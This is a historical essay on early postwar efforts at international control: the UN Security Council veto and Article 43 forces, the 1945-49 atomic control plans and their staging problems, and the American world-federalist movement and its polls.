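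James argues that the number of vetoes and their scope could easily have been different, but that the organisation could not have existed without at least three. This seems right, because neither Moscow nor the Senate would have accepted a body that could order action against its own country. A council without vetoes also could not have enforced a decision against the Soviet Union or the United States without risking a major war. The political scientist John Ikenberry has argued that leading states accept limits on their own power after a great war to make a new order acceptable to others, but the Charter limited the five permanent members very little. The council was supranational for the other members, who agreed to carry out its decisions, but it remained intergovernmental for the five, even though a war between them was the greatest danger to peace.

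### Why the Senate agreed

In March 1945 the New York newspaper *PM* polled US senators confidentially. No senator was opposed, but only 53 said they would or probably would vote for the new organisation, 11 short of the 64 needed if all 96 voted. Another 34 had reservations and would not commit. The situation resembled 1919, when most senators wanted some form of league but could not agree on its terms.

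Roosevelt had learned from Wilson's failure and put senior Republicans on the delegation to San Francisco, including Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a former isolationist who might otherwise have led the opposition. According to Seton Hall University's *The Context for UNA-USA Programs and Activities*, nearly two-thirds of the public approved of ratification in July and only 3% opposed it, leaving about a third with no clear view. The Senate voted on 28 July, before the war with Japan had ended.

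Haynes and Ignatieff find no evidence that differences between the League's Covenant and the Charter explain the Senate's opposite votes on them. They overlook Article 10 of the Covenant, which promised to protect every member's territory and had no counterpart in the Charter. Vandenberg was delighted that the veto was so conservative "from a nationalist standpoint", and Henry Cabot Lodge's grandson, who also served in the Senate, said his grandfather would have approved of the treaty. The 89 to 2 vote for the Charter is therefore weak evidence that senators had come to accept supranational authority over their own country.

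### The armed forces promised under Article 43

The Charter contained one strongly supranational commitment. Under Article 43, all members promised to make armed forces and facilities available to the Security Council "on its call". Each state would first settle the details in a special agreement, which its legislature could reject. The troops would belong to national armies, so the plan was closer to France's 1932 proposal that states pledge medium bombers to the League than to a true international force.

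A Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives, was responsible for the planning. The council gave it this task in February 1946 and a year later set a deadline of 30 April 1947. Relations between Washington and Moscow worsened in the meantime. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch objected that the veto could protect states that broke an atomic agreement, and in March 1947 Truman asked Congress for aid to help Greece and Turkey resist communist pressure.

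The committee met its deadline with a report of 41 articles, which the United Nations' *Article 43* reproduces. The five powers agreed outright on 25 of them, and the Soviet Union accepted two more conditionally. They agreed, for instance, that they would supply most of the forces at first and that each contingent would keep its own national commander. The table shows their main disagreements.

| Issue | United States, Britain and China | Soviet Union |
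|---|---|---|
| What each of the five contributes | Comparable forces overall, with different mixes of land, sea and air units | Equal forces in both size and composition, unless the council approves an exception |
| Where the forces wait | Anywhere a state has a legal right to station them | In their own country, with an exception for former enemy states |
| When they leave after an operation | As soon as possible, on dates the council sets | Within 30 to 90 days, unless the council decides otherwise |
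| Use of other members' bases | A general guarantee | No mention of bases, and other help only under specific agreements |

France sided with the first group on contributions and withdrawal but had its own wording on the other two points.

The plan failed because the five permanent members could not agree on what forces each should contribute. The Soviet draft required contributions of the same size and composition, but the five were very unequal at sea and in the air. The United States could have offered no more aircraft carriers or heavy bombers than the weakest of them could match. The draft allowed exceptions only by a decision of the Security Council, which Moscow could veto. Under the rival text, the UN's air and naval forces would have been largely American and British, and they could have been stationed at bases near the Soviet Union.

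The withdrawal rules show the same suspicion. If the council had to set the date for troops to leave, any permanent member could keep them in place by vetoing it. Under the Soviet text, troops would leave automatically unless the council approved an extension, which any permanent member could veto.

Neither side had to fear an attack by this force, because each could veto its use. The two sides quarreled over the military position a rival might gain during an operation against someone else, even one both had approved. This was purely a concern about relative gains, and the veto did not relieve it.

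In June 1947 the Security Council provisionally adopted most of the articles that the five permanent members had agreed on. It then failed to agree on contributions of forces, and after a meeting on 15 July it never returned to the report. No state has ever signed an agreement under Article 43. In 1950 the council could back the defence of South Korea because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings, but it had to rely on forces that governments volunteered.

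### The promise of a later review

At San Francisco the smaller states also secured a procedure for reviewing the Charter. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the General Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council (nine since 1968) can call a review conference, and no permanent member can veto the call. If no conference had met by 1955, the proposal would go on the Assembly's agenda automatically, and the required Assembly vote would fall to a simple majority. But any amendment would need ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Council, so any one of the five could block it.

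Some Americans hoped to use the review to turn the UN into a federation, but by 1955 few governments were eager for a review conference. The Soviet bloc was opposed, and Britain and France were reluctant. The State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, written for that year's American delegation, recommended deciding in principle to hold a conference without setting a date. It ruled out 1956 because of the presidential election, and it did not expect a conference to rewrite the Charter. It also reported that no substantial number of states had strongly demanded a conference, and that governments generally blamed the UN's weaknesses on its members' policies rather than on its rules.

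In November 1955 the Assembly resolved to hold the conference "at an appropriate time". The Security Council agreed the next month, although the Soviet Union voted against. A committee open to every member state was supposed to choose the date. The Assembly kept renewing the committee's mandate until 1967, when it let the committee continue without a deadline, and the conference has never met.

In *Reviving Article 109* (August 2026), Sharei argued that opposition from the permanent members need not be final. Only one of the five voted to enlarge the Security Council in 1963, yet all of them ratified the change within two years. This precedent gives the argument limited support, because the enlargement added only elected seats and left every veto in place. Brazil, India and South Africa have nonetheless jointly called for a review conference, according to the political scientist Justin Haner.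 If two-thirds of the General Assembly agreed, the votes of nine of the council's ten elected members would be enough to convene one, even if all five permanent members objected.

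## The plans for an international atomic authority, 1944 to 1949

Fifty governments signed the UN Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, and the United States exploded the first atomic bomb three weeks later. Almost nobody at the San Francisco conference knew about the bomb project, so the Charter has no rules on atomic weapons.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, a consultant to the Manhattan Project, met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on international control. His July memorandum to Roosevelt, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe, asked for a complete exchange of information, some guarantee of common security, and cooperation among scientists. Bohr did not work out who would own or inspect anything, what would happen to existing plants and weapons, or how to deal with violators. He left his meeting with Roosevelt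 believing he had made an impact, but Roosevelt mainly came to suspect that he was a security risk. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, were reaching similar conclusions inside the government. In September 1944 they estimated that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They wanted to share scientific information freely, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international organisation carry out inspections.

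Secretary of War Henry Stimson at first hoped to trade atomic information for liberal reforms inside the Soviet Union. He had given up on this by the time he wrote *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), shortly before he retired. In it he proposed a covenant in which the Soviet Union would not develop a bomb, while the United States and Britain would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bombs they had. The covenant had no safeguards or penalties. Some who heard him present it to the cabinet thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

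In November 1945, Bush proposed the first plan with much detail. A UN agency would begin by spreading scientific information and opening basic research to foreign scientists. UN inspectors would then start work, while states gradually exchanged details of their raw materials and plants and, eventually, their most secret know-how. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. States would keep ownership of everything, so the plan is at level 3 of the scale.

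In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project that built the bomb, made a tentative suggestion for what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. The country would keep making the explosive material but announce that it was storing it as metal bars instead of assembling bombs, and would later invite inspectors to check. They thought the only drawback was that the country would need time to prepare the material before using it. This was one of the few suggestions under which the United States would have acted first.

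Secretary of State James Byrnes took a modified version of the Bush plan to Moscow in December. He omitted key passages on carrying it out in stages and had to restore them after Truman objected. Stalin agreed to create a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the question, and the General Assembly set it up on 24 January 1946.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

That month Byrnes also formed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, partly to keep atomic diplomacy in his own department and away from Congress. The committee had five consultants draft *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. David Lilienthal, who chaired the group, had run a federal electricity agency, and three of the others were industrial executives. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory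 that designed the bomb, taught the others the physics and led the drafting.

The consultants thought inspection alone was too weak, because most of the work needed for a bomb is also needed for atomic power. If states owned the mines, refineries and plants, an inspector would often have to judge what the owner intended. Governments would also have reason to go as far towards a bomb as the rules allowed, and to suspect each other of going further. A state could also plausibly hide a plant. In August 1946 Groves told the American negotiators that any of the processes used at Oak Ridge, the uranium works in Tennessee, would not be difficult to hide in a large factory, according to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946).

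The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed making the dangerous activities illegal for states. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, and the plants that made bomb material. Any national plant of this kind would be a violation, so no one would need to debate its purpose. The authority would also do its own research, including research on weapons, so that its staff would recognise a new route to a bomb.

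The authority would spread its plants across several countries. If the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil, no country would start with a monopoly. The report proposed no penalties. Other states would have to treat a seizure as a warning and protect themselves before the violator could build a bomb.

States could still run their own power stations under licence and inspection, but the consultants relied on the hope that the fuel could be "denatured". Oppenheimer suggested mixing it with another isotope of the same element, which would make it useless as an explosive but leave it usable in a reactor. Because isotopes of an element are chemically almost identical, a state could not remove the added one by ordinary chemistry. The report acknowledged, however, that a large and skilled effort could separate the isotopes.

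Other scientists and Groves soon criticised denaturing as impractical. According to a press release of 9 April, reproduced as the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Groves consulted the State Department and then called together leading Manhattan Project scientists to review the idea. By June even the American delegation thought the public had overestimated it.

Zaidi and Dafoe write that denaturing is not technically possible. This is slightly overstated for uranium, since most nuclear power stations now run on uranium too dilute for a bomb. But a state with an enrichment plant can concentrate it again, and reactors also produce plutonium that can be used in weapons. The error badly damaged the plan, which relied on a line between dangerous and safe activities to leave most of the civilian industry in national hands. Without a reliable line, the authority would have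 had to own or guard much more.

The report owed much to the movement that atomic scientists had started after Hiroshima. About thirty of them went to Washington between October and December 1945 to lobby officials and give interviews, and Oppenheimer brought many of their ideas into the draft. But the scientists put more effort into campaigning for civilian rather than military control of American atomic energy than into examining the international plans. Many officials also thought them naive. George Kennan, the State Department's leading expert on the Soviet Union, called them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".

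### Baruch's plan and the Soviet counterplan

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and insisted on changing it.

Baruch's speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the authority and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them. It was less firm on ownership, giving the authority "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and allowing the arrangements for mining to vary from place to place. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this as shifting mining and refining to private industry, although Baruch still wanted the authority to bring the world's uranium and thorium "under its dominion". One of its earliest tasks would be a complete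 survey of both.

Zaidi and Dafoe also hold that the punishment could have included atomic attack. Baruch did not mention this in the speech, but his advisers were discussing it. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, had advised Baruch that a majority of the Security Council should be able to authorise atomic retaliation. Leahy also wanted no limit on American bomb production until inspection had been tested and found effective.

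Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft convention that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and then destroy existing ones within three months. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* notes that the draft was unacceptable to Truman because it did not provide for inspections. He refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that others could not arm.

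| Plan | Who owns the dangerous plants | Who inspects | When US bombs go | How violators are punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, November 1945 | States | The UN, from the second stage | In the last stage, by conversion to peaceful uses | No set penalty |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | The authority | The authority, mostly by running the plants itself | At the end, with no date and no decision on whether to destroy them | No set penalty |
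| Baruch, June 1946 | The authority owns or manages them | The authority | Once control is working, on terms left to the treaty | Swift penalties, with no veto |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | States | Nobody at first | Within three months | Each state's own laws |

The Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans are at level 4. Gromyko's original draft is at level 2 at most, because each state would have had to find out for itself whether the others were complying.

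On 31 July Gromyko told a committee that critics had misread him and that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. But the Soviet Union would have kept its veto, so the Council could not have imposed sanctions on Moscow against its will. Gromyko also thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

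Baruch made the veto the main public issue. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all thought this was a mistake, because if a great power broke the treaty, a veto could not stop the other members from taking whatever action they liked, including war. They were right about punishment, but the veto also mattered to the authority's ordinary work, such as deciding where to build plants. Moscow had a real grievance here, because the United States and its allies had a majority in most UN bodies. The Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised Gromyko, expected that any controlling organisation would in practice probably be American.

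### Who would go first

The staging problem arose again over the order of steps, and it was a more serious obstacle than the veto. An example with invented numbers shows how hard it was to solve.

Suppose Moscow values a completed agreement at 5 and staying out at 0. If it reveals its uranium deposits and atomic plants and Washington then abandons the plan, Moscow loses 3, because it has shown a rival with atomic bombs where to aim them. If $p$ is the probability that Washington will finish, Moscow should accept only if

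$$5p - 3(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{3}{8}$$

The 37.5% threshold is more demanding than it sounds, because Groves thought that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. Since the survey came near the start, the United States could have quit in any of those years with the information already in hand. If Moscow thought it 80% likely each year that Washington would carry on, the chance of completion would be $0.8^5$, or about 33%, which is below the threshold. Moscow would have needed roughly 82% confidence for every year, and an American presidential election was due in 1948.

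The survey would also have changed Washington's incentives. Suppose that finishing the plan is worth 4 to the United States, but stopping after the survey, with its bombs intact and a list of Soviet targets, is worth 6. A U.S. government that follows its interests will then stop, so Moscow should set $p$ close to zero however sincere the negotiators are. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

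Wallace saw the problem at the time. He wrote to Truman in July 1946 that Moscow had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that Baruch was asking to see both at once. In an extract published by History Matters, Wallace also asked how continued bomb production and air bases "spread over half the globe" looked to other nations.

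Gromyko's proposed sequence was no better for the Americans. Suppose Washington values a completed agreement at 4, but loses 12 if it destroys its bombs and Moscow secretly builds some. It should then agree only if it is at least 75% confident that Moscow will comply, and without inspectors it had little hope of being that confident. Sharing knowledge was also risky, because nobody could take it back. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants acknowledged that passing on any part of what the United States knew could speed up a rival's effort to build a bomb.

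Smaller steps would have helped somewhat. If Moscow's loss from an abandoned plan fell from 3 to 1, its threshold would drop from 37.5% to about 17%. The consultants proposed spreading plants among countries to reduce such losses, but this would have helped only once the plants existed.

Washington could also have made a gesture that gave up little, such as storing bomb material as bars. Restricted Data's *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the immediate cessation of bomb manufacture 1946* (2012) discusses a memo in which Baruch's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, analysed whether to stop making bombs immediately. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs during most of the process. A halt would have answered that complaint, though it would not have protected the Soviet Union from the survey. The Americans could have reversed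 it easily, and it was probably the best available way to find out whether Moscow was interested.

### The vote and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet position changed in the autumn. The historian David Holloway traces this change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov. On 12 October Skobel'tsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov proposed adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved this two days later.

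On paper, this took the Soviet proposal from level 2 to level 3, and it is the best evidence that Moscow might have bargained. But Molotov's stated reason was that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for omitting control. The inspectors would have belonged to a system in which Moscow had a veto, and Gromyko still wanted to settle the weapons ban first. Holloway does not think Stalin and Molotov necessarily considered an agreement possible or even desirable.

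The Atomic Energy Commission voted on 30 December 1946 on a report containing Baruch's main proposals. According to a cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home that evening, ten members approved it and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. Gromyko objected that the report did not clearly put the control system under the Security Council, that its proposals on the veto amounted to revising the Charter, and that a decision to prohibit atomic weapons should come first. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the cable shows that it took place in the commission.)

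The report passed the commission despite the abstentions, but the plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the result a tribute to the proposal's fairness. Baruch left his post within days. By early 1947 the plan had no real chance of adoption, according to OSTI, although debate continued into 1948. Oppenheimer, having decided that nobody could negotiate with the Soviet Union on the subject, asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

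On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The test surprised most American military planners and intelligence officers.

### Why the plans failed

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, meaning that so many causes worked against agreement that better policymaking alone would probably not have produced one. This seems right overall, but the causes were not equally important.

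Stalin's commitment to a Soviet bomb was probably the most important obstacle to the plans. He began a crash programme in August 1945, before the United States had a detailed plan to offer, and he firmly opposed foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. A diplomat's memory after so long is weak evidence, but it fits what Stalin did.

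Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. It is therefore possible, but unlikely, that Stalin would have shown restraint if he had expected the same from Washington, which would make the situation a Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Stalin does not seem to have feared an arms race, and he thought he could catch up or compensate with conventional forces. Mutual restraint would also have left only the Americans with engineers who had built a bomb.

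American reluctance alone might have been enough to stop an agreement. The United States was rapidly demobilising and could not have defended Europe against the Soviet army, so many officials saw the bomb as essential. They also expected to keep their monopoly for a long time. From November 1945 Groves usually estimated that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed that December controlled 97% of world output.

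Bush and Conant's estimates were much more accurate, but secrecy rules had kept them and other doubters from arguing their case widely. Most people who heard Groves assumed that he knew more than they did. Secrecy also hid how few bombs the United States had. In January 1946, war planners assumed that they needed 196 bombs, and at the end of that year the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the number in 1947.

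Better information about the Soviet bomb program would probably have made American officials try harder to reach an agreement, since a monopoly that is about to end is worth less. It would not have settled whether international controls or nuclear disarmament should come first, and it might have made some officials more afraid of Soviet cheating.

A spy scare also reduced public and official support for international control. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet agents had been operating in Canada and the United States. Groves may have been the newspapers' source. Even some scientists became more cautious after rumours that a congressional committee would investigate colleagues at Oak Ridge. The scare came before the Acheson-Lilienthal Report was finished, and it probably made Truman more inclined to choose a negotiator whom conservatives trusted. But it mostly added to the distrust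 that quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran were already causing.

(Groves's own record on secrecy was mixed. In August 1945 he supported publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.)

Baruch's changes probably affected who got the blame more than the outcome. The attack on the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. But under the unmodified Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Moscow would also have had to reveal its atomic facilities long before the United States gave up its bombs. A more flexible negotiator could have dropped the language about punishment, but he would still have needed an order of steps both governments could accept.

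### Were the two sides serious?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda, and that the Soviet government wanted good publicity and information about the American programme.

The notes of the American delegation's meeting with senior officers on 22 August 1946 support part of this. Groves wanted to conduct the talks so that the world would see the plan as fair and reasonable, whether or not the Russians were likely to accept it. If they refused, he reasoned, Washington could count on the support of the world, and especially of American scientists, for whatever it did next. John Hancock, one of Baruch's closest associates, said the delegation had no intention of compromising on basic principles. Another associate, Ferdinand Eberstadt, opposed even discussing an alternative plan, because people might conclude that the first had been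 designed to fail and that the real aim was an atomic alliance against Russia.

Yet most of the meeting dealt with problems that would matter only if the plan went ahead. Participants discussed who would certify that a stage was complete and whether the Military Staff Committee should have a say in where large plants were located. Admiral Richmond Turner was willing to open all American industrial plants to inspection if other countries did the same. The participants would have had little need to settle such details in private if the plan had been purely propaganda.

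The bombs were the most awkward subject. Baruch had told the commission in June that the United States was ready to "proscribe and destroy" the weapon. In August Turner pointed out that the country had made no definite commitment to destroy its stocks, and he thought the public's belief in such a commitment might be dangerous. General George Kenney wanted to keep a stockpile in trust for the Security Council. Hancock admitted that the delegation had not fully decided whether any bombs should exist. The Soviet government was therefore right to think American disarmament uncertain, though it had no access to these discussions.

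The American negotiators seem to have been sincere about their plan, but only on terms that required them to give up little, and they were comfortable with a Soviet refusal. Soviet sincerity is harder to judge because far fewer Soviet records are available. Molotov's move towards accepting inspection looks more like a response to bad publicity than a change of aim.

### Preventive war

Some Americans thought their country should use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. Generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities attacked with atomic bombs. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and peace campaigner, argued for threatening war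 as part of a plan for world peace.

An attack on the Soviet Union was never close to becoming policy in the 1940s. The public was tired of war, and Soviet forces would probably have responded by occupying much of Europe. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of the important targets were. Belief in a long American monopoly made both an attack and an agreement seem unnecessary. Serious discussion of an attack grew in Washington only after 1949, when the Soviet Union already had a bomb.

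### What would have had to be different

Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different historical circumstances could have produced international control. For example, if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have accepted a junior position in the world. That would have removed the biggest obstacle in Moscow, but the Senate and the American military would still have resisted giving up the bomb.

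Fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia would have made each side more confident that the other would complete the steps it had begun. A successful American strike, or a threat that Moscow believed, might have stopped the Soviet programme, but that would have imposed control by force rather than by agreement between great powers.

Equality in both atomic and conventional strength would have eased the staging problem most directly, because two states with similar arsenals can give up similar things at the same time. In 1946 the United States had bombs to surrender, while the Soviet Union had mainly secrets. But equality would not have settled the dispute over inspection, because the Soviet Union could still have feared what foreign inspectors would learn.

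Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest that leaders with much more foresight, or much more fear of an arms race, might have agreed. This is the most plausible of their possibilities, because it requires no change in the balance of power and people such as Bohr and Bush had already made the case. But American and Soviet leaders would both have had to think this way. Most American policymakers looked no more than about ten years ahead, and expected to keep their lead for that long. Stalin expected to catch up. Neither government believed that it was likely to lose an atomic arms race, or that the race might ruin both countries.

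## The world government movement and American opinion, 1945 to 1953

While governments argued over the Baruch Plan, private citizens in the United States were campaigning for a world government. They believed that the atomic bomb had left no other way to avoid destruction, and some of their language had become respectable. In January 1946 President Truman told Congress that the UN had to develop into the representative of "the world as one society". That autumn, according to Yoder, 53 of the 65 congressional candidates who answered a questionnaire approved of turning the UN into a federation with majority rule. (Candidates who disliked the idea probably had less reason to reply.)

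In February 1947 five groups met in North Carolina and merged into the United World Federalists (UWF). Its president in the early years was Cord Meyer, a former Marine who had lost an eye on Guam and attended the founding of the UN as an aide to an American delegate.

### What the federalists wanted

Meyer explained the programme to a Harvard audience in October 1949. The Harvard Crimson's *Meyer Sees a Political Union Of World in Our Generation* (1949) lists five powers he wanted the UN to have: to prevent the use or threat of force, to settle disputes between states and enforce its decisions, to control military force, to manage some scientific processes (including atomic power), and to raise revenue. The fourth is close to the power of Baruch's proposed atomic authority, which is at level 4 of the scale. The others put Meyer's plan at level 5, a general government above states, although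 it would have dealt only with preventing war.

Federalists called this position minimalist. Maximalists thought that a world government also needed powers over economic and social questions, because injustice and poverty caused wars. Their best-known text was a draft world constitution that eleven people, including Robert Hutchins of the University of Chicago, published in 1948. According to Wofford, in *One Worlders*, it included a president, a supreme court and a "chamber of guardians", and was meant only as a seed that might "take a thousand years to grow". The minimalists thought a world government was needed much sooner, so they asked for less. Their plan avoided the questions of property and trade on which Washington and Moscow disagreed most, but it still required both to give up their armies.

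The movement was also divided over who should belong and how to begin. The UWF wanted to amend the UN Charter and include every country. At its first general assembly it dissociated itself from anyone who would exclude the Soviet Union or welcome its refusal to join. A rival group, World Republic, consisted mostly of young people from the Chicago area who had left school to campaign. It wanted a "people's convention" instead of a reformed UN. The Atlantic Union movement, which grew out of Clarence Streit's book *Union Now*, wanted to federate the North Atlantic democracies and leave the Soviet Union out.

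Many scholars thought a world community had to exist before a world government could. The historian Harold Bradley argued in 1960 that a federation needs an existing sense of community, which the American states had after their revolution but the world lacked after 1945. Alan Cranston, who succeeded Meyer as the UWF's president, had rejected the view that only like-minded peoples can share a government. He said in 1950 that people set up governments because they have to live together and find it difficult to do so peacefully.

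Cranston had a point, since many governments rule groups that dislike each other. But they can usually do so because they are stronger than any of those groups. A world government would have had to be stronger than either the United States or the Soviet Union. The federalists proposed to disarm both, which raises the staging problem again.

### Growth at home and abroad

The five founding groups had about 18,000 members between them. By 1949 the UWF had 45,000, each paying three dollars a year, in 720 local chapters. It was still small compared with Britain's Peace Ballot of 1935, which had drawn half a million volunteers from a much smaller population.

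The federalists did better with resolutions. Robert Lee Humber, a North Carolina lawyer, lobbied state legislatures almost single-handedly, and by 1948 he had persuaded sixteen to ask the federal government to support world federation. His first success came in his own state in 1941, so the idea had some appeal before the public knew about the atomic bomb.

Voters in Massachusetts endorsed the UWF's position in a referendum by about nine to one. In the autumn of 1948 Connecticut voters did so by 130,548 to 11,467, or 92%. But about 880,000 people in Connecticut voted for president that day, so roughly five in six either ignored the question or never received it, and the result was not binding.

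In June 1949 eight thousand people came to Madison Square Garden to support a resolution in Congress. The resolution would have made it a goal of American foreign policy to develop the UN into a world federation. Its sponsors were Senator Charles Tobey, 21 other senators and more than a hundred members of the House, nearly a quarter of each chamber. Several members sponsored separate versions, including Representative Chet Holifield (Congressional Record, 1949).

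This was the high point of the movement's elite support. But the sponsors chose a concurrent resolution, which only expresses the opinion of Congress, so a senator could sign it without agreeing to place American soldiers under anyone else's command. Truman spoke warmly of the idea in 1946, but his government never proposed a federation to other states, so the idea failed the first of the four tests of feasibility.

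Campaigners in other countries tried to bypass governments. Farmer's *Plan for Representation in World Constituent Assembly at Geneva, 1950* proposed an assembly with one elected representative for every million people. According to the plan, branches of a Crusade for World Government were organising unofficial votes in several European countries for the summer of 1950, modelled on the Peace Ballot. Tennessee sent two delegates to the convention, but hardly anyone else came, and Wofford remarks that the movement was largely ignored.

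After conferences in Copenhagen in 1953 and London in 1954, the World Association of Parliamentarians for World Government used *Proposals for United Nations Charter Revision* to ask every government to support turning the UN into a federation. The Charter came up for review in 1955, but the review never led to a conference.

### How question wording made a majority

The federalists often cited polls. Several did find majorities for remarkable proposals, but others from the same years found hardly any support. The table shows the most important polls. The 1945 figures come from Jackson's *The Quarter's Polls* (1946), which collects results from several polling organisations, and the 1946 figures come from the National Opinion Research Center's *The Climate of Opinion in the United States and Other Countries* (1947).

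| Date | Pollster | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Gallup | Should the UN Security Council control the secret of making atomic bombs, or should the United States keep it? | UN 14%, United States 73% |
| September 1945 | National Opinion Research Center | If the world organisation tries to stop the use of atomic bombs, which would work better: a UN that is "a kind of world government" and bans them, or a world police force that has its own? | World government 54%, police force 31% |
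| August 1946 | Gallup | Should the UN become a world government that controls every country's armed forces, America's included? | Yes 54%, no 24% |
| August 1946 | Roper | If every other country gave up its army and navy and contributed to an international police force, should the United States go along? | Willing 52%, not willing 33% |
| August 1946 | Roper | If every other country gave a world organisation its military secrets and allowed continuous inspection, should the United States go along? | Willing 47%, not willing 38% |
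| March 1947 | Roper | Should America form separate alliances, count on the UN, or start plans for a world government? | Alliances 10%, UN 55%, world government 17% |
| April 1948 | Roper, as cited by Meyer | Should the United States take the lead in making the UN a strong federation? | Yes 63% |

The first two rows come from the same month, but support for UN authority over the bomb is 14% in one and 54% in the other. Gallup asked about giving away something Americans already had. Respondents to the other question were asked only how the UN should try to stop atomic war, so someone who thought the UN should stay out of it entirely could still have picked the world government as the better method. Gallup repeated its question in October and found 17% for UN control and 71% for keeping the secret.

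People probably overestimated the value of secrecy. In the October poll, 65% also expected other nations to develop atomic bombs. Eberhart (1947) found the same combination in long interviews from the summer of 1946. Most people who opposed UN control of the bomb had just told the interviewer that other countries could build one fairly soon. They generally understood the proposal as handing the secret to foreigners, and many didn't connect the two answers. Some of the same public accepted the general idea of an organisation in which the United States would have to follow the decisions of a majority of nations.

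The two Roper questions from 1946 begin with "if every other country". Respondents therefore did not have to consider who would go first or who would verify compliance, the issues then holding up the atomic talks. They could sincerely answer "willing" and still oppose every plan any government had proposed.

Writers citing the result have sometimes omitted the condition. Yoder reports a 1946 Gallup poll in which 52% favoured replacing national armed forces with an international police force, 24% were opposed and 22% were undecided, which adds up to only 98%. The 52% appears to come from Roper's poll, which found 33% unwilling. The 24% and 22% match the results of Gallup's separate question about making the UN a world government. Yoder, or the *Newsweek* article he cites, seems to have combined the two polls, making opposition to a police force look smaller than it was. Gallup still gives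 54% for its own question in a timeline of its polling history.

Pollsters could also lower support by mentioning a drawback. In the spring of 1946, 56% of Americans told the National Opinion Research Center that they would favour a UN law against atomic weapons even if the United States had to destroy its stockpile. Only 39% would accept international inspection if it meant other countries learned how the United States made its bombs. The center concluded that majorities shrank as proposals for disarmament and a world police force became more specific.

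Canadians answered in much the same way. In December 1945, 58% wanted Britain, Canada and the United States to keep the details of the bomb secret, and 32% would have given them to a world government. But in a later poll, a clear majority were willing to hand the country's armed forces, and even its atomic bomb materials, to a world parliament "provided leading countries did the same".

The 17% result in 1947 has a different explanation. Gallup had asked people to accept or reject a stronger UN, whereas Roper asked them to choose between policies. The existing UN was by far the most popular choice in Roper's full results, given in *American Attitudes* (Stein 1947). Many people who said yes to Gallup would probably have chosen the existing UN if offered it. The two polls therefore suggest that a majority would tolerate a world government and about a sixth preferred one. They don't show that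 support fell by two-thirds in seven months. Roper was impressed that the 17% outnumbered the 10% who wanted to give up on international organisation.

The 63% figure from 1948 is the weakest of all. Yoder takes it from a letter that Meyer, president of the organisation whose proposal the poll supposedly endorsed, wrote to *The New York Times* on 4 April. Meyer's paraphrase does not show what people were asked or what alternatives they had, and the earlier results show how much those details matter. The figure therefore cannot show that support had almost quadrupled since the previous spring.

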